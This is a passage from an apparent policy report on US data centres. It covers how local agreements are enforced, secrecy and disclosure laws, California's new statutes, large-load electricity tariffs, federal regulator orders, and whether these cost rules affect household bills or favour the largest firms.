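The Federation of American Scientists interviewed officials and others, several of whom knew of no data centre that had shut down or been formally decommissioned. Terms that require an owner to clear the site are therefore almost untested. The Federation concludes that most enforcement provisions are theoretical so far. For now, the wording of the agreements is the main evidence of how well they could be enforced.

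Enforcement requires someone with both the right to sue and a reason to do so. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* says the city administration is responsible for enforcement in Lancaster, and warns that local political will may limit what a government enforces. A new mayor, for example, may not want a dispute with the city's largest taxpayer. Residents usually can't sue over a contract they did not sign, unless it gives them that right.

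In some places, community groups can sign an agreement themselves, often promising in return to support the project or at least not oppose it. Columbia Law School notes that local governments' authority to make such contracts varies by state. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wants residents to lead monitoring and enforcement. The AI Now Institute is more sceptical of these agreements because a few people may make concessions on behalf of neighbours who never agreed to them. It prefers laws that protect everyone.

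Residents have some power over how a government grants approval. In Prince William County, Virginia, where developers had proposed 37 data centres near a Civil War battlefield, local groups sued over the rezoning. A judge overturned it because the county had not made the plans available to the public as its notices promised. In Frederick County, Maryland, however, the state's highest court blocked a referendum on land that the council had set aside for data centres, holding that zoning ordinances are not open to referendum.

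A promise also has to be specific enough for someone to show that it was broken. Lancaster's agreement limits water use to 20,000 gallons a day, which is easy to check against a meter, but it sets no decibel limit and lets the city complain about noise only once every two years. Frederick County's agreement sets a maximum of 55 decibels at the property line, compared with 70 under the ordinary zoning rules. In Marysville, Ohio, the developer only has to cooperate on roads in a "commercially reasonable" way, and in Pima County, Arizona, the developer can decide whether to make the payments that the agreement projects.

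A clear limit is of little use if the locality can't check whether the owner is keeping to it. St. Louis requires annual reports on electricity, water and waste heat, and annual noise measurements by an outside company. Festus requires no ongoing reports on water or energy. El Paso can inspect the site once a year, with an escort from the developer. Water utilities and environmental advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that their most consistent frustration was the lack of standard reports for each facility, which they would need to compare actual use with what the developer had promised.

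Money already set aside is safer than a right to claim it later. Lancaster's developers back their payments with a letter of credit, which obliges a bank to pay if they don't. Marysville can recover up to three years of taxes if the data centre stops operating for more than a year, and a legal claim on the property secures the debt. Such safeguards matter most for decommissioning, because a company that closes a data centre may already be bankrupt.

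Fines are often far too small. Benton County, Arkansas, fines companies $1,000 for violating its data-centre ordinance, an amount the AI Now Institute considers insufficient for a billion-dollar company. Anthropic first agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month in rent for Colossus, so the fine would equal about two seconds' rent. Even a $1,000 fine every day for a year would total less than 15 minutes' rent. Some cities would have to amend their codes to impose larger fines.

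Revoking the permit would matter to the owner, but a council may hesitate to do it because it would lose the tax revenue and might face a long lawsuit. Penalties that grow with the size of the failure, like El Paso's cuts to the tax rebate, are easier to use. St. Louis's terms set payments in advance for shortfalls in hiring and tax revenue. These automatic penalties all protect jobs or public revenue, while a locality usually has to start a dispute to enforce a limit on noise or water.

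Some agreements make that dispute harder to win. Festus and DeKalb, Illinois, have given up the right to a jury trial and to certain kinds of damages. Pima County can't ask a court to order the developer to do what it promised. If the developer fails to match its electricity use with renewable energy, the county can only negotiate and then ask for non-binding mediation.

When a data centre is sold, the developer's promises may not bind the new owner. Frederick County's agreement binds later owners of the land, and the developer needs the county's written approval before transferring its obligations. Marysville's developer does not need the city's consent to transfer its agreement to a company that buys its assets, and it is no longer liable once it gives notice. Cedar Rapids requires the city's consent and a written commitment from the new owner, except for leases and some transfers of the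 developer's assets.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Residents can't influence an agreement if they don't know about it. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to discuss a project in public. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed an NDA, according to the AI Now Institute's *Transparency*. Developers argue that publicity can tip off competitors and affect negotiations over tax incentives. That is a fair reason to keep a site search quiet for a few months, but a much weaker reason to hide a project's water use from the people voting on it.

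Some places limit secrecy instead of banning it. Pima County now requires 90 days of full disclosure before a vote, during which any NDA expires. Officials can also refuse to proceed. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, would not support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

State legislatures are also considering bans on NDAs that keep data-centre plans from public review. New Jersey's Senate passed one in October (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals*, 2026), and a Pennsylvania Senate committee approved a similar ban (*Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*). Pennsylvania's governor has also announced an order that makes certain state tax incentives depend on disclosure, which gives developers a reason to disclose without any change to zoning law.

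The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), or S.5054, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July. It covers data centres with a power demand of at least 25 MW, whether or not they run AI. Their operators would have to:

- estimate their water use, electricity use and backup power at least 180 days before opening;
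- report the actual figures every year, including monthly water and electricity use, for publication by the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency;
- pay up to $50,000 a day if they negligently fail to report, or up to $100,000 a day if they knowingly fail to report or mislead.

The bill would also cancel any part of an NDA that blocks these disclosures, and it would protect utilities and local governments from lawsuits by the operator if they comply. A separate part would stop AI data centres from writing off equipment early for tax purposes unless they meet a green-building standard.

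S.5054 would let states collect the reports and impose fines themselves, but it does not name a federal agency to collect penalties in states that don't, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out. The law firm considered the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends. The maximum penalty would be $36.5 million a year, which is large for a small operator but only about 0.25% of Anthropic's original annual rent for Colossus.

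A House bill from Representative Eugene Vindman would go further, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Companies would have to disclose who owns a data centre and whether the owner had signed NDAs with public officials (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). That would help in a case like Razor5, the shell company in Indiana. But S.5054 would not make operators report how many chips they have or who rents them, so its reports would reveal little about who gets the compute.

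### California's seven laws

California has gone further than Congress. On 21 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws on data centres, which Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*, lists by subject:

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| SB 886, SB 1168 and AB 2383 | Direct the state regulator to make data centres pay for their grid connections and upgrades |
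| AB 2469 | Prevents local governments from approving a new or expanded data centre until the developer discloses its projected water use |
| AB 2619 | Requires operators to report their water sources and consumption |
| AB 1577 | Adds further reporting requirements |
| SB 887 | Ends blanket exemptions from environmental review |

Developers also have to pay for any upgrades needed to supply their water, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026), which cites the governor's office.

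Under AB 2469, a developer that withholds its water estimate can't get an approval, so the state doesn't have to detect a violation and decide whether to punish it, as it would with a fine. The law works less well when an estimate turns out to be wrong, which is why the later reports under AB 2619 matter.

California's environmental law lets residents sue if an agency skips a required review or does it badly. By ending the blanket exemptions from that law, SB 887 has given neighbours a way to challenge a project without relying on a contract or a willing city council.

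A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a similar water-disclosure bill, AB 93, according to Hanson Bridgett's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed Data Center Law Relating to Water Supply*. He said he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules without understanding their effect on businesses and consumers. Public opposition to data centres has grown since. In a July poll, nearly three-quarters of Californians opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

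The new laws are too recent to have produced evidence of their effects. Based on descriptions by Maxwell and the governor's office, none of them deals with access to compute.

### Delay and uneven rules

Technology and business groups argued that California's package of bills unfairly singles out data centres and could discourage building (Miller, 2026, *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor*). The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, said more regulation could make the state less competitive.

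Developers have good reason to fear delay. The $110 million that Frederick County obtained equals less than three days' income at Colossus's original rent. This comparison overstates developers' earnings, because rent is not profit and a company that owns only the building earns much less than one that also owns the chips. But it helps explain why developers offer such large sums for quick approval, and why threatening delay gives a county more influence than threatening a fine.

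Conditions don't always take long to settle. St. Joseph County approved Amazon's campus within about eight months of the company owning the land, though the county wanted the project. California has responded to complaints about delay by allowing faster court decisions on legal challenges to projects that meet state standards for energy, water and fuel use and show that they won't shift costs to other ratepayers.

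The complaint about uneven rules is harder to answer. Some localities define a data centre by its floor area and others by its water or electricity use, and the Federation of American Scientists found no uniform definition. A company planning sites in ten counties may need ten sets of studies, and large firms can afford the lawyers more easily than small ones. Pennsylvania's legislature has considered a model ordinance that would reduce these differences while letting municipalities decide whether to adopt it.

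Rules that apply only to data centres can also draw claims of discrimination. A locality can instead regulate all very large electricity users, including factories. The AI Now Institute warns that manufacturers may then join the opposition, and that a data centre could escape the rules by becoming more efficient.

Supporters of conditions reply that the alternative may be outright refusal of projects. Clear conditions might win over residents who would otherwise demand a ban. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has acknowledged that technology companies should have talked to residents before proposing projects, according to Maxwell. California's experience so far offers limited support for the idea that conditions reduce demand for bans. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that cities and counties had passed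 or proposed since June, but some of that period came before the state laws.

A detailed agreement can also protect developers against future rules. DeKalb has agreed that local laws passed after the project's approval won't apply to the project unless the developer accepts them. In Frederick County, any later zoning or legislative action that restricts the data centre's use counts as a breach of contract. A locality that accepts such terms may be unable to add a condition on compute later.

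## Who pays for a data centre's power and grid connections?

A data centre pays its own electricity bill, but other customers can end up paying for some of the lines and power plants that serve it. Since 2025 some utilities and state regulators have reduced that risk through contracts that make very large customers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. These contracts protect other customers fairly well from the cost of unused power lines, but they do little to limit wholesale power prices, which can rise for everyone when data centres add demand faster than companies build power plants.

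### How the cost reaches other customers

A regulated utility can't simply choose its prices. It shows the state regulator what the system costs, and the regulator decides how much the utility may collect from customers each year. The amount is roughly:

operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × value of the utility's equipment)

Depreciation spreads the cost of a line or power plant over its working life, often several decades, and the rate of return pays the investors who funded it. The regulator then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households and factories, and sets prices that should bring in each class's share.

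Once a utility has built a line and the regulator has accepted the cost, the utility can recover that cost from its customers however little power the line carries. If a large customer uses less than the utility expected, the utility collects too little, and the regulator will probably raise other customers' prices at the next review.

Suppose a utility's grid costs $100 million a year and serves customers with a combined demand of 1,000 MW. A data-centre operator then asks for another 200 MW.

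| What happens | Grid cost per year | Demand that shares it | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100 million | 1,000 MW | $100,000 |
| Upgrades add $10 million; it uses 200 MW | $110 million | 1,200 MW | $91,667 |
| Upgrades add $10 million; it uses 100 MW | $110 million | 1,100 MW | $100,000 |
| Upgrades add $10 million; it never opens | $110 million | 1,000 MW | $110,000 |
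| Upgrades add $30 million; it uses 200 MW | $130 million | 1,200 MW | $108,333 |

When the upgrades are cheap and the data centre opens as planned, other customers pay about 8% less because the data centre helps to pay for the existing grid. If it never opens, they pay 10% more. In the last row, the data centre meets all its commitments, but other customers pay 8% more because the new equipment costs more per megawatt than the old.

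The sums at stake are large in the eastern United States. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale power market for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of those gigawatts. One utility, AES Ohio, expects new demand to nearly triple its peak by 2032.

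Nobody knows how much of this demand will appear. A developer can ask several utilities about the same project but build it only once, so a utility that built capacity for every request would build far too much.

### What AEP Ohio makes data centres pay

A large-load tariff makes the customer bear more of the risk that its plans will change. AEP Ohio, which serves much of central and southern Ohio, has had one since 2025. It and the utility at New Carlisle are both owned by American Electric Power (AEP). AEP Ohio says the tariff covers new data centres and expansions of at least 25 MW, while existing data centres are exempt for now.

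| Part of the tariff | What it is for | AEP Ohio's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | Brings in money for the grid when the customer uses little power | Up to 85% of reserved capacity, compared with 65% before |
| Contract length | Keeps payments coming while the utility pays off its equipment | Up to four years to build up demand, then at least eight more |
| Deposit or other collateral | Gives the utility something to claim if the customer goes bankrupt | Higher for companies without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves |
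| Exit fee | Covers part of the cost if the customer leaves early | Three years of minimum payments |
| Separate customer class | Lets the regulator track and charge data centres' costs separately | A price schedule for data centres only |

Most of these terms come from a summary by the law firm Vorys, which adds that the exit fee is not always an option. The 85% minimum payment is the top of a sliding scale, which AEP says gives small and mid-sized data centres more flexibility, though news reports often describe it as a flat rate. The percentage applies to reserved capacity, the most power a customer may draw at one time, although AEP describes it as a share of the "energy" a customer has subscribed to. It is not a charge for energy, so an idle data centre doesn't have to buy electricity it never used.

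Suppose a data centre reserves 200 MW but uses 100 MW, the full 85% applies, and the utility charges an illustrative $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand. The utility would need $2 million a month to cover the 200 MW it prepared for.

| Rule | Demand billed | Monthly payment | Amount not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100 MW | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Old 65% minimum | 130 MW | $1.3 million | $0.7 million |
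| New 85% minimum | 170 MW | $1.7 million | $0.3 million |

The new minimum cuts the uncovered amount by 70%. If the company left at the start of the eight-year period, it would pay an exit fee of $61.2 million, compared with $163.2 million if it stayed and paid the minimum throughout. The utility would then need another customer for the line. It also needs one when an ordinary contract ends after 12 years, because it still has decades of the line's cost to recover.

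The AEP Ohio tariff also doesn't cover the cost of power plants. Ohio customers buy their electricity separately from the service of delivering it, so the minimum payment protects other customers only from the cost of underused wires. In states where the utility owns the plants, a similar tariff can cover both costs.

Charges like these add little to the price of compute. At October's H100 price, the chips at New Carlisle would rent for about $19.6 billion a year. The minimum bill estimated for a 1,000 MW site in Indiana is $332 million, less than 2% of that. The site's full power bill would be higher, and the comparison ignores discounts for large customers. A small developer may still struggle to provide collateral even when it can afford the monthly charge.

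### What happened to the queue

AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data centres before the tariff existed. Fifty customers had asked it for a total of 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. In May 2024 the utility asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for new rules. Its first proposal included contracts of at least 10 years, S&P Global reported.

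Two groups then offered the commission rival settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and an Ohio manufacturers' group signed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state office that represents households, signed the other. The Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that the technology companies' settlement would have put more costs on residential bills. The commission chose AEP Ohio's settlement on 9 July 2025 and told the utility to start connecting data centres again, according to PUCO (2025).

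Developers now had to pay for a study of their project, and AEP (2025) told PJM that the fee was non-refundable. They requested studies for about 13,000 MW at 36 sites. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports, citing the utility's letter to the commission, that developers had signed contracts for 5,642 MW by February 2026. That is 43% of the capacity studied and about 19% of the original 30,000 MW.

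AEP Ohio takes the drop in its queue as proof that the tariff removed speculative projects, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Many of the lost projects probably were speculative, since the largest drop came when developers first had to pay for a study. But some serious developers might also have gone to states with easier terms, a risk that the free-market Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns about. The queue figures don't show which projects were speculative and which moved to another state.

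Total demand from AEP Ohio's customers has peaked at between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. Even the signed contracts would raise that peak by at least half if every data centre used its full capacity at the peak.

Ohio's manufacturers opposed the tariff, although it applies only to data centres. Their expert witness testified that it could add several billion dollars to customers' costs, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association also pointed out that AEP had told investors the contract minimums were increasing its revenue. Higher revenue doesn't have to hurt other customers, because they have less to pay if the regulator counts the minimum payments towards the cost of the grid. Otherwise, the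 utility keeps the money and customers get little protection.

The manufacturers also object to AEP Ohio's forecasts. In February 2026 they accused the utility of still overstating demand by at least 3.3 gigawatts, which raises what customers pay to keep enough power plants available, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. AEP's September 2025 projections to PJM did include projects that had only paid for a study, and more than half of the studied capacity had no signed contract by February. The manufacturers therefore have a reasonable case, though the projections may have allowed for some projects dropping out.

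The tariff hasn't stopped AEP from asking to raise bills. WYSU (2026) reported in May that the company had requested increases, largely to pay for new transmission lines that data-centre growth required.

### The White House pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March 2026. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation their data centres need and to pay for all the grid upgrades. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) adds that they will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not". AEP Ohio's minimum payment is based on the same idea.

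Building means putting up a power plant, perhaps next to the data centre. Bringing means arranging for someone else's new plant to join the grid, and buying means signing a contract for power. Buying adds to the supply only if the contract pays for a new plant, because a contract with an existing plant takes power that other customers were using. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) describes the promise as covering "new generation resources", which would rule out contracts with existing plants. Neither document sets a deadline or defines how new a plant has to be. The companies could also sell spare power to utilities (Newsday, 2026), which might help other customers when demand is high.

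Nobody can enforce the pledge itself. The proclamation calls it national policy, but it names no agency to check compliance and contains no penalty. A household whose bill went up would have no grounds to sue. The promise becomes enforceable only if a company puts it into a contract with a utility, or if a regulator writes it into a tariff.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed the AEP Ohio settlement that the state adopted in 2025. They may have changed their minds since, or accept the principle but dislike particular terms. Either way, their signatures don't show what they will agree to when a utility proposes an 85% minimum and a 12-year contract.

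In July the White House added 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data-centre developers and 23 governors, all Republicans, to its ratepayer pledge, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. The utilities and governors may matter more than the original signers because they help set electricity rates. Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, and that critics said a voluntary pledge was closer to a photo opportunity. Energy-market experts had already doubted in March that the pledge would protect households, according to Colman, Miller and Long (2026) in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*.

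Some companies have made their own promises. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. Anthropic, which was not among the March signers, promised in February to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need. Anthropic mostly rents data centres from other companies, so Amazon's or SpaceX's arrangements with the local utility often matter more than its own.

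A signed contract is stronger evidence than any of these statements. Amazon has one with AES Ohio, which committed to subtract Amazon's payments from the transmission costs it recovers from its other customers. FERC has received several such agreements, in which a large customer guarantees a minimum contribution to grid costs.

### The Power for the People Act

Congress could turn some of these promises into law. Representative Paul Tonko of New York introduced the *Power for the People Act of 2026* (H.R. 8241) on 9 April with 16 co-sponsors, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill aims to promote separate customer classes for data centres and separate queues for connecting them to the grid. It covers sites with demand above 50 MW, and sites with the same owner in the same utility area can count as one.

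The bill's aim is for grid operators to use the queues to reward data centres that pay for upgrades or agree to use less power when supplies are short. Under such an agreement, the operator could interrupt a data centre's power before cutting off other users and before an emergency began. FERC would set minimum standards for the agreements.

The bill treats rising demand from homes, hospitals and universities as ordinary growth, separate from data centres. But its definition of a data centre excludes only federally owned ones, so a state university's computing centre larger than 50 MW would be in the same category as Amazon's data centres.

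An opening statement in the bill says that a grid operator does not discriminate unduly by using a special queue to delay or refuse data centres. Such statements have no legal force of their own. The issue of discrimination became more important in October, when FERC objected to a PJM plan partly because it might be discriminatory.

### What the federal regulator has decided

States decide what households pay for electricity, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate grid and wholesale sales. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to standardise how large customers connect to the grid. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones, rather than writing a single national rule. The law firm Willkie (2026) compares this with earlier proceedings that changed rules company by company and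 limited lawsuits. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted.

The order to PJM covers new customers of at least 50 MW at a single site. FERC found, provisionally, that PJM's rules appear unreasonable because they don't provide for:

- a clear process for studying and serving large customers;
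- public, searchable data on the grid upgrades that these customers need and what the upgrades cost;
- an agreement that guarantees a minimum payment if the expected demand is smaller than planned or never arrives;
- cheaper or faster kinds of service for customers that can reduce their use when the grid is under strain.

AEP Ohio's tariff protects its own customers, but a state tariff can't cover every risk because utilities in a region share the cost of some power lines. Regulators in Kansas told FERC that the minimum payments required in their state couldn't protect customers if the grid operator planned new lines for a data centre elsewhere in the region and the data centre never materialised.

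FERC would require the guarantee from whoever buys transmission service on the data centre's behalf, which is often a utility. That utility would then need its own contract with the data centre to recover the money. Households could therefore still bear the cost if either the federal or the state rules were missing.

The order doesn't change existing contracts or the way PJM divides the cost of regional upgrades among customers. Consumer advocates from five states complained to FERC in July that the cost division was left unchanged, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. They are right about this, since FERC wrote that it did not intend to alter those methods. FERC says better data will let states charge the right customers, but a state can only divide the costs assigned to it and can't send a share back to the state where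 the data centre is.

FERC has gone further on data centres that connect directly to a power plant. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer them new kinds of service, and in June it settled some of the prices and terms (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). A data centre that agrees to limit what it draws from the grid can pay for less grid service. According to Certrec, a compliance firm, Commissioner Judy Chang also wanted a minimum charge so that large customers would pay for relying on the grid. A minimum charge is sensible because a data centre may still need the grid when its power plant breaks down.

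In autumn the dispute shifted from who should pay for power lines to who should pay for power plants. PJM had planned to start buying emergency generating capacity on 30 September, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The Energy Department then urged PJM to track delayed and cancelled projects so that the customers responsible would pay for new plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

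On 9 October FERC rejected most of PJM's separate plan for connecting large customers. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, had wanted to cut power to data centres during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) summarised the decision as leaving the question largely to the states. PJM has therefore so far failed to turn the White House slogan "bring your own power" into a rule.

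Grid operators submitted new proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity, and cost data (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Any new rules could still be challenged in court. The law firm White & Case questions whether FERC has enough evidence about each operator, since it relied mainly on evidence from a general rulemaking.

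### Do data centres raise household bills?

The best general evidence that new demand can lower electricity prices comes from comparing states. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand had grown most over the previous five years. This is likely because more customers share the fixed cost of the grid (see the second row of the first table).

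The finding has limits. Cheap electricity attracts data centres and factories, so some of the link may be due to low prices causing growth. Much of the period also came before the largest AI campuses, when many grids had spare capacity. A utility with no spare capacity left is closer to the last row of the table, where other customers' costs rise even though the data centre pays its full share.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from PJM's capacity auctions. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest, and customers cover the cost through their bills. Every plant that sells capacity in an area gets the same price, which depends on the most expensive plant PJM needs.

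Suppose PJM needs 1,000 MW for its existing customers and can buy it for $50 per megawatt per day. A data centre adds 100 MW of demand, and the owners of the only plants left will not sell for less than $200.

| | Price per MW per day | Existing customers pay | Data centre pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the data centre | $50 | $50,000 a day | Nothing |
| With the data centre | $200 | $200,000 a day | $20,000 a day |
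| With the data centre and 100 MW of new plants at $50 | $50 | $50,000 a day | $5,000 a day |

In the middle row, the data centre pays its whole bill, but existing customers still pay four times as much for the same capacity. A minimum payment on power lines does not prevent this increase. Enough new generation can prevent it, so "build, bring, or buy" could be valuable if companies added the plants before they started drawing power.

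PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, made a similar comparison by recalculating a real auction without data centres. It estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had raised the cost of capacity for 2025–26 by about $9.3 billion. Customers across PJM share this cost, including those in places with no data centres. The calculation keeps the supply of power plants fixed, so it measures only the effect in that auction. Higher prices should encourage companies to build more plants, but a shortage of gas turbines and slow grid connections can delay new plants for years.

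The two findings are compatible. Data centres can lower the cost of delivering each unit of electricity by helping to pay for existing wires, and can also raise the price of the electricity itself by using up scarce generation. A household's bill includes both. Whether the total goes up depends on how much spare capacity the grid had, how much the upgrades cost, and whether new plants arrive in time. The Berkeley study averages across years and states with different markets, while the monitor looked at one market during a shortage.

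Overstated forecasts can also raise bills before anyone builds a data centre, because PJM buys capacity for expected demand. PJM's auction for 2027–28 fell 6,600 MW short of its target, according to Certrec, and PJM at first planned to buy 6,800 MW of emergency supplies. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If PJM needs only 630 MW, more than nine-tenths of the planned purchase was for demand that utilities no longer expect.

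## Do rules that make developers pay favour the largest firms?

Rules that make data-centre developers pay probably give the largest firms some advantage, mainly because those firms can avoid the deposits that smaller ones have to raise. Higher electricity bills matter less, since power makes up only about 7% of the yearly cost of a large AI site. Nobody has shown that such rules drove serious smaller builders out of the market, and the best-documented case, in Ohio, is inconclusive.

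### Equal rates, unequal deposits

AEP Ohio charges the same rates to two companies that reserve the same capacity, but it may require collateral from only one of them. A company must provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of its minimum charges over the whole contract, unless it has credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds cash worth more than ten times the required collateral.

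The table below assumes an illustrative charge of $10 a month per kilowatt. It covers only the eight years after the ramp-up period, so the full requirement would be higher.

| Reserved capacity | Minimum demand billed | Minimum charges over eight years | Collateral | Cash needed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW (72.5%) | $34.8 million | $17.4 million | $174 million |
| 200 MW | 170 MW (85%) | $163.2 million | $81.6 million | $816 million |
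| 1,000 MW | 850 MW (85%) | $816 million | $408 million | $4.1 billion |

The minimum payment is based on a smaller share of capacity for small sites, rising from about 60% at 25 MW to 85% at about 117 MW. The collateral rule favours rich companies, whatever the size of the site. Hyperscalers that spend more than $150 billion on capital projects in a quarter can hold $4.1 billion in cash, but a start-up planning a 50 MW site may not have $174 million.

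If the start-up paid 12% a year to raise its $17.4 million in collateral, that would cost it about $2.1 million a year. This is nearly half its minimum bill, but less than 1% of the site's total yearly cost. Raising the $17.4 million before any customer has paid rent would be harder than covering that yearly cost.

Smaller firms also find it harder to predict their demand. A data centre that forecasts accurately pays the same rates as before the tariff, according to the Ohio commission's July 2025 order, which Walmart (2025) submitted in a Florida rate case. A hyperscaler can move its own work into a half-empty building, but a colocation firm, which rents space and power to other companies, has to wait for tenants. University research grants seldom last 12 years.

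The Data Center Coalition warned Pennsylvania's regulator that "heavy collateral very early in the process" could shut out projects that were still securing land, permits or grid studies. In *Testimony of Lucas Fykes on Behalf of the Data Center Coalition*, Fykes argued that collateral rules should not promote "homogeneity in the market" and that developers need realistic time to sign tenants. But the coalition also represents the largest companies, and some of its requests would help them most, such as its request to reduce or waive collateral for projects with well-capitalised parent companies.

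In Ohio, Amazon, Google and Microsoft opposed the stricter tariff. Their opposition is only weak evidence that it doesn't favour them, because a rule can cost a company money and still hurt its rivals more. Their alternative would have applied to data centres from 50 MW instead of 25 MW, sparing some smaller ones. Most of its signatories opposed any collateral requirement and pointed out that AEP Ohio knew of no customer of 25 MW or more that had gone bankrupt in the past ten years. The commission kept the requirement but let a financial sponsor meet it by co-signing the contract, which helps a start-up with a wealthy backer more than an independent one.

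### Who left the queue?

A counterargument is that deposits help serious small builders by removing speculative projects ahead of them in the queue. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, counts over a terawatt of requests from large electricity users in US queues and considers the vast majority highly speculative. Many developers have no financing or equipment orders. AEP's utilities in Indiana, West Virginia and Kentucky acquired 750 MW of generating capacity for data centres that never materialised, according to EUCI, a training company for the energy industry.

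Before the state's tariff, even a well-prepared newcomer couldn't get a connection in central Ohio, because AEP Ohio had stopped signing agreements with new data centres in March 2023. According to Vorys, the utility now tries to study requests in the order they arrive, and a developer that misses a deadline goes to the back of the line. When a speculative 500 MW project drops out, a smaller one behind it can move up.

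About 17,000 MW left AEP Ohio's queue when developers had to show control of a site and pay for a study. The study cost $10,000 for sites under 50 MW and at most $100,000 for larger ones. Hardly any company able to build a data centre would have left because of that fee alone, though some may have left because of the contract terms they would face later.

Another 7,400 MW or so dropped out before developers signed contracts and provided collateral. If the tariff shut out serious smaller builders, most of them would be in this group. But New Project Media reports AEP Ohio's totals by region rather than by company, so they can't show whether any project left because its owner couldn't raise the collateral.

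Few of these projects were small. The 36 sites that requested studies averaged about 360 MW each. The tariff doesn't apply to a new data centre below 25 MW unless it shares a location with others and their combined demand exceeds that limit.

The clearest advantage for large firms comes from contracts signed before the tariff took effect. These cover 12,219 MW of data-centre capacity, or 68% of the total AEP Ohio now has under contract, and the utility exempts those customers from the new terms. AEP told PJM that most data-centre customers with contracts at its Ohio and Indiana utilities were large hyperscalers. Many of the biggest companies therefore have easier terms than a newcomer, at least until they expand by 25 MW or more. The exemption could also end in AEP Ohio's pending rate case.

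Texas is a rough comparison. AEP's utility there has 36 gigawatts of large projects with signed letters of agreement. Its finance chief told investors that hyperscalers now account for more than half of the Texas load, according to Utility Dive. Other developers therefore still have a substantial share, although some may be building for hyperscalers.

The energy consultancy E3 (2026) found that tariff designs vary so widely that it is difficult to compare what customers pay, so comparing more states would not easily settle the question.

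### What a doubled power bill does to the price of a token

Epoch AI has modelled a typical hyperscaler's data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing hardware. The site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. The model assumes a power price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an extra 14% of electricity for cooling and other overheads, and average use of 71%. The yearly electricity bill is then:

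1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $591 million

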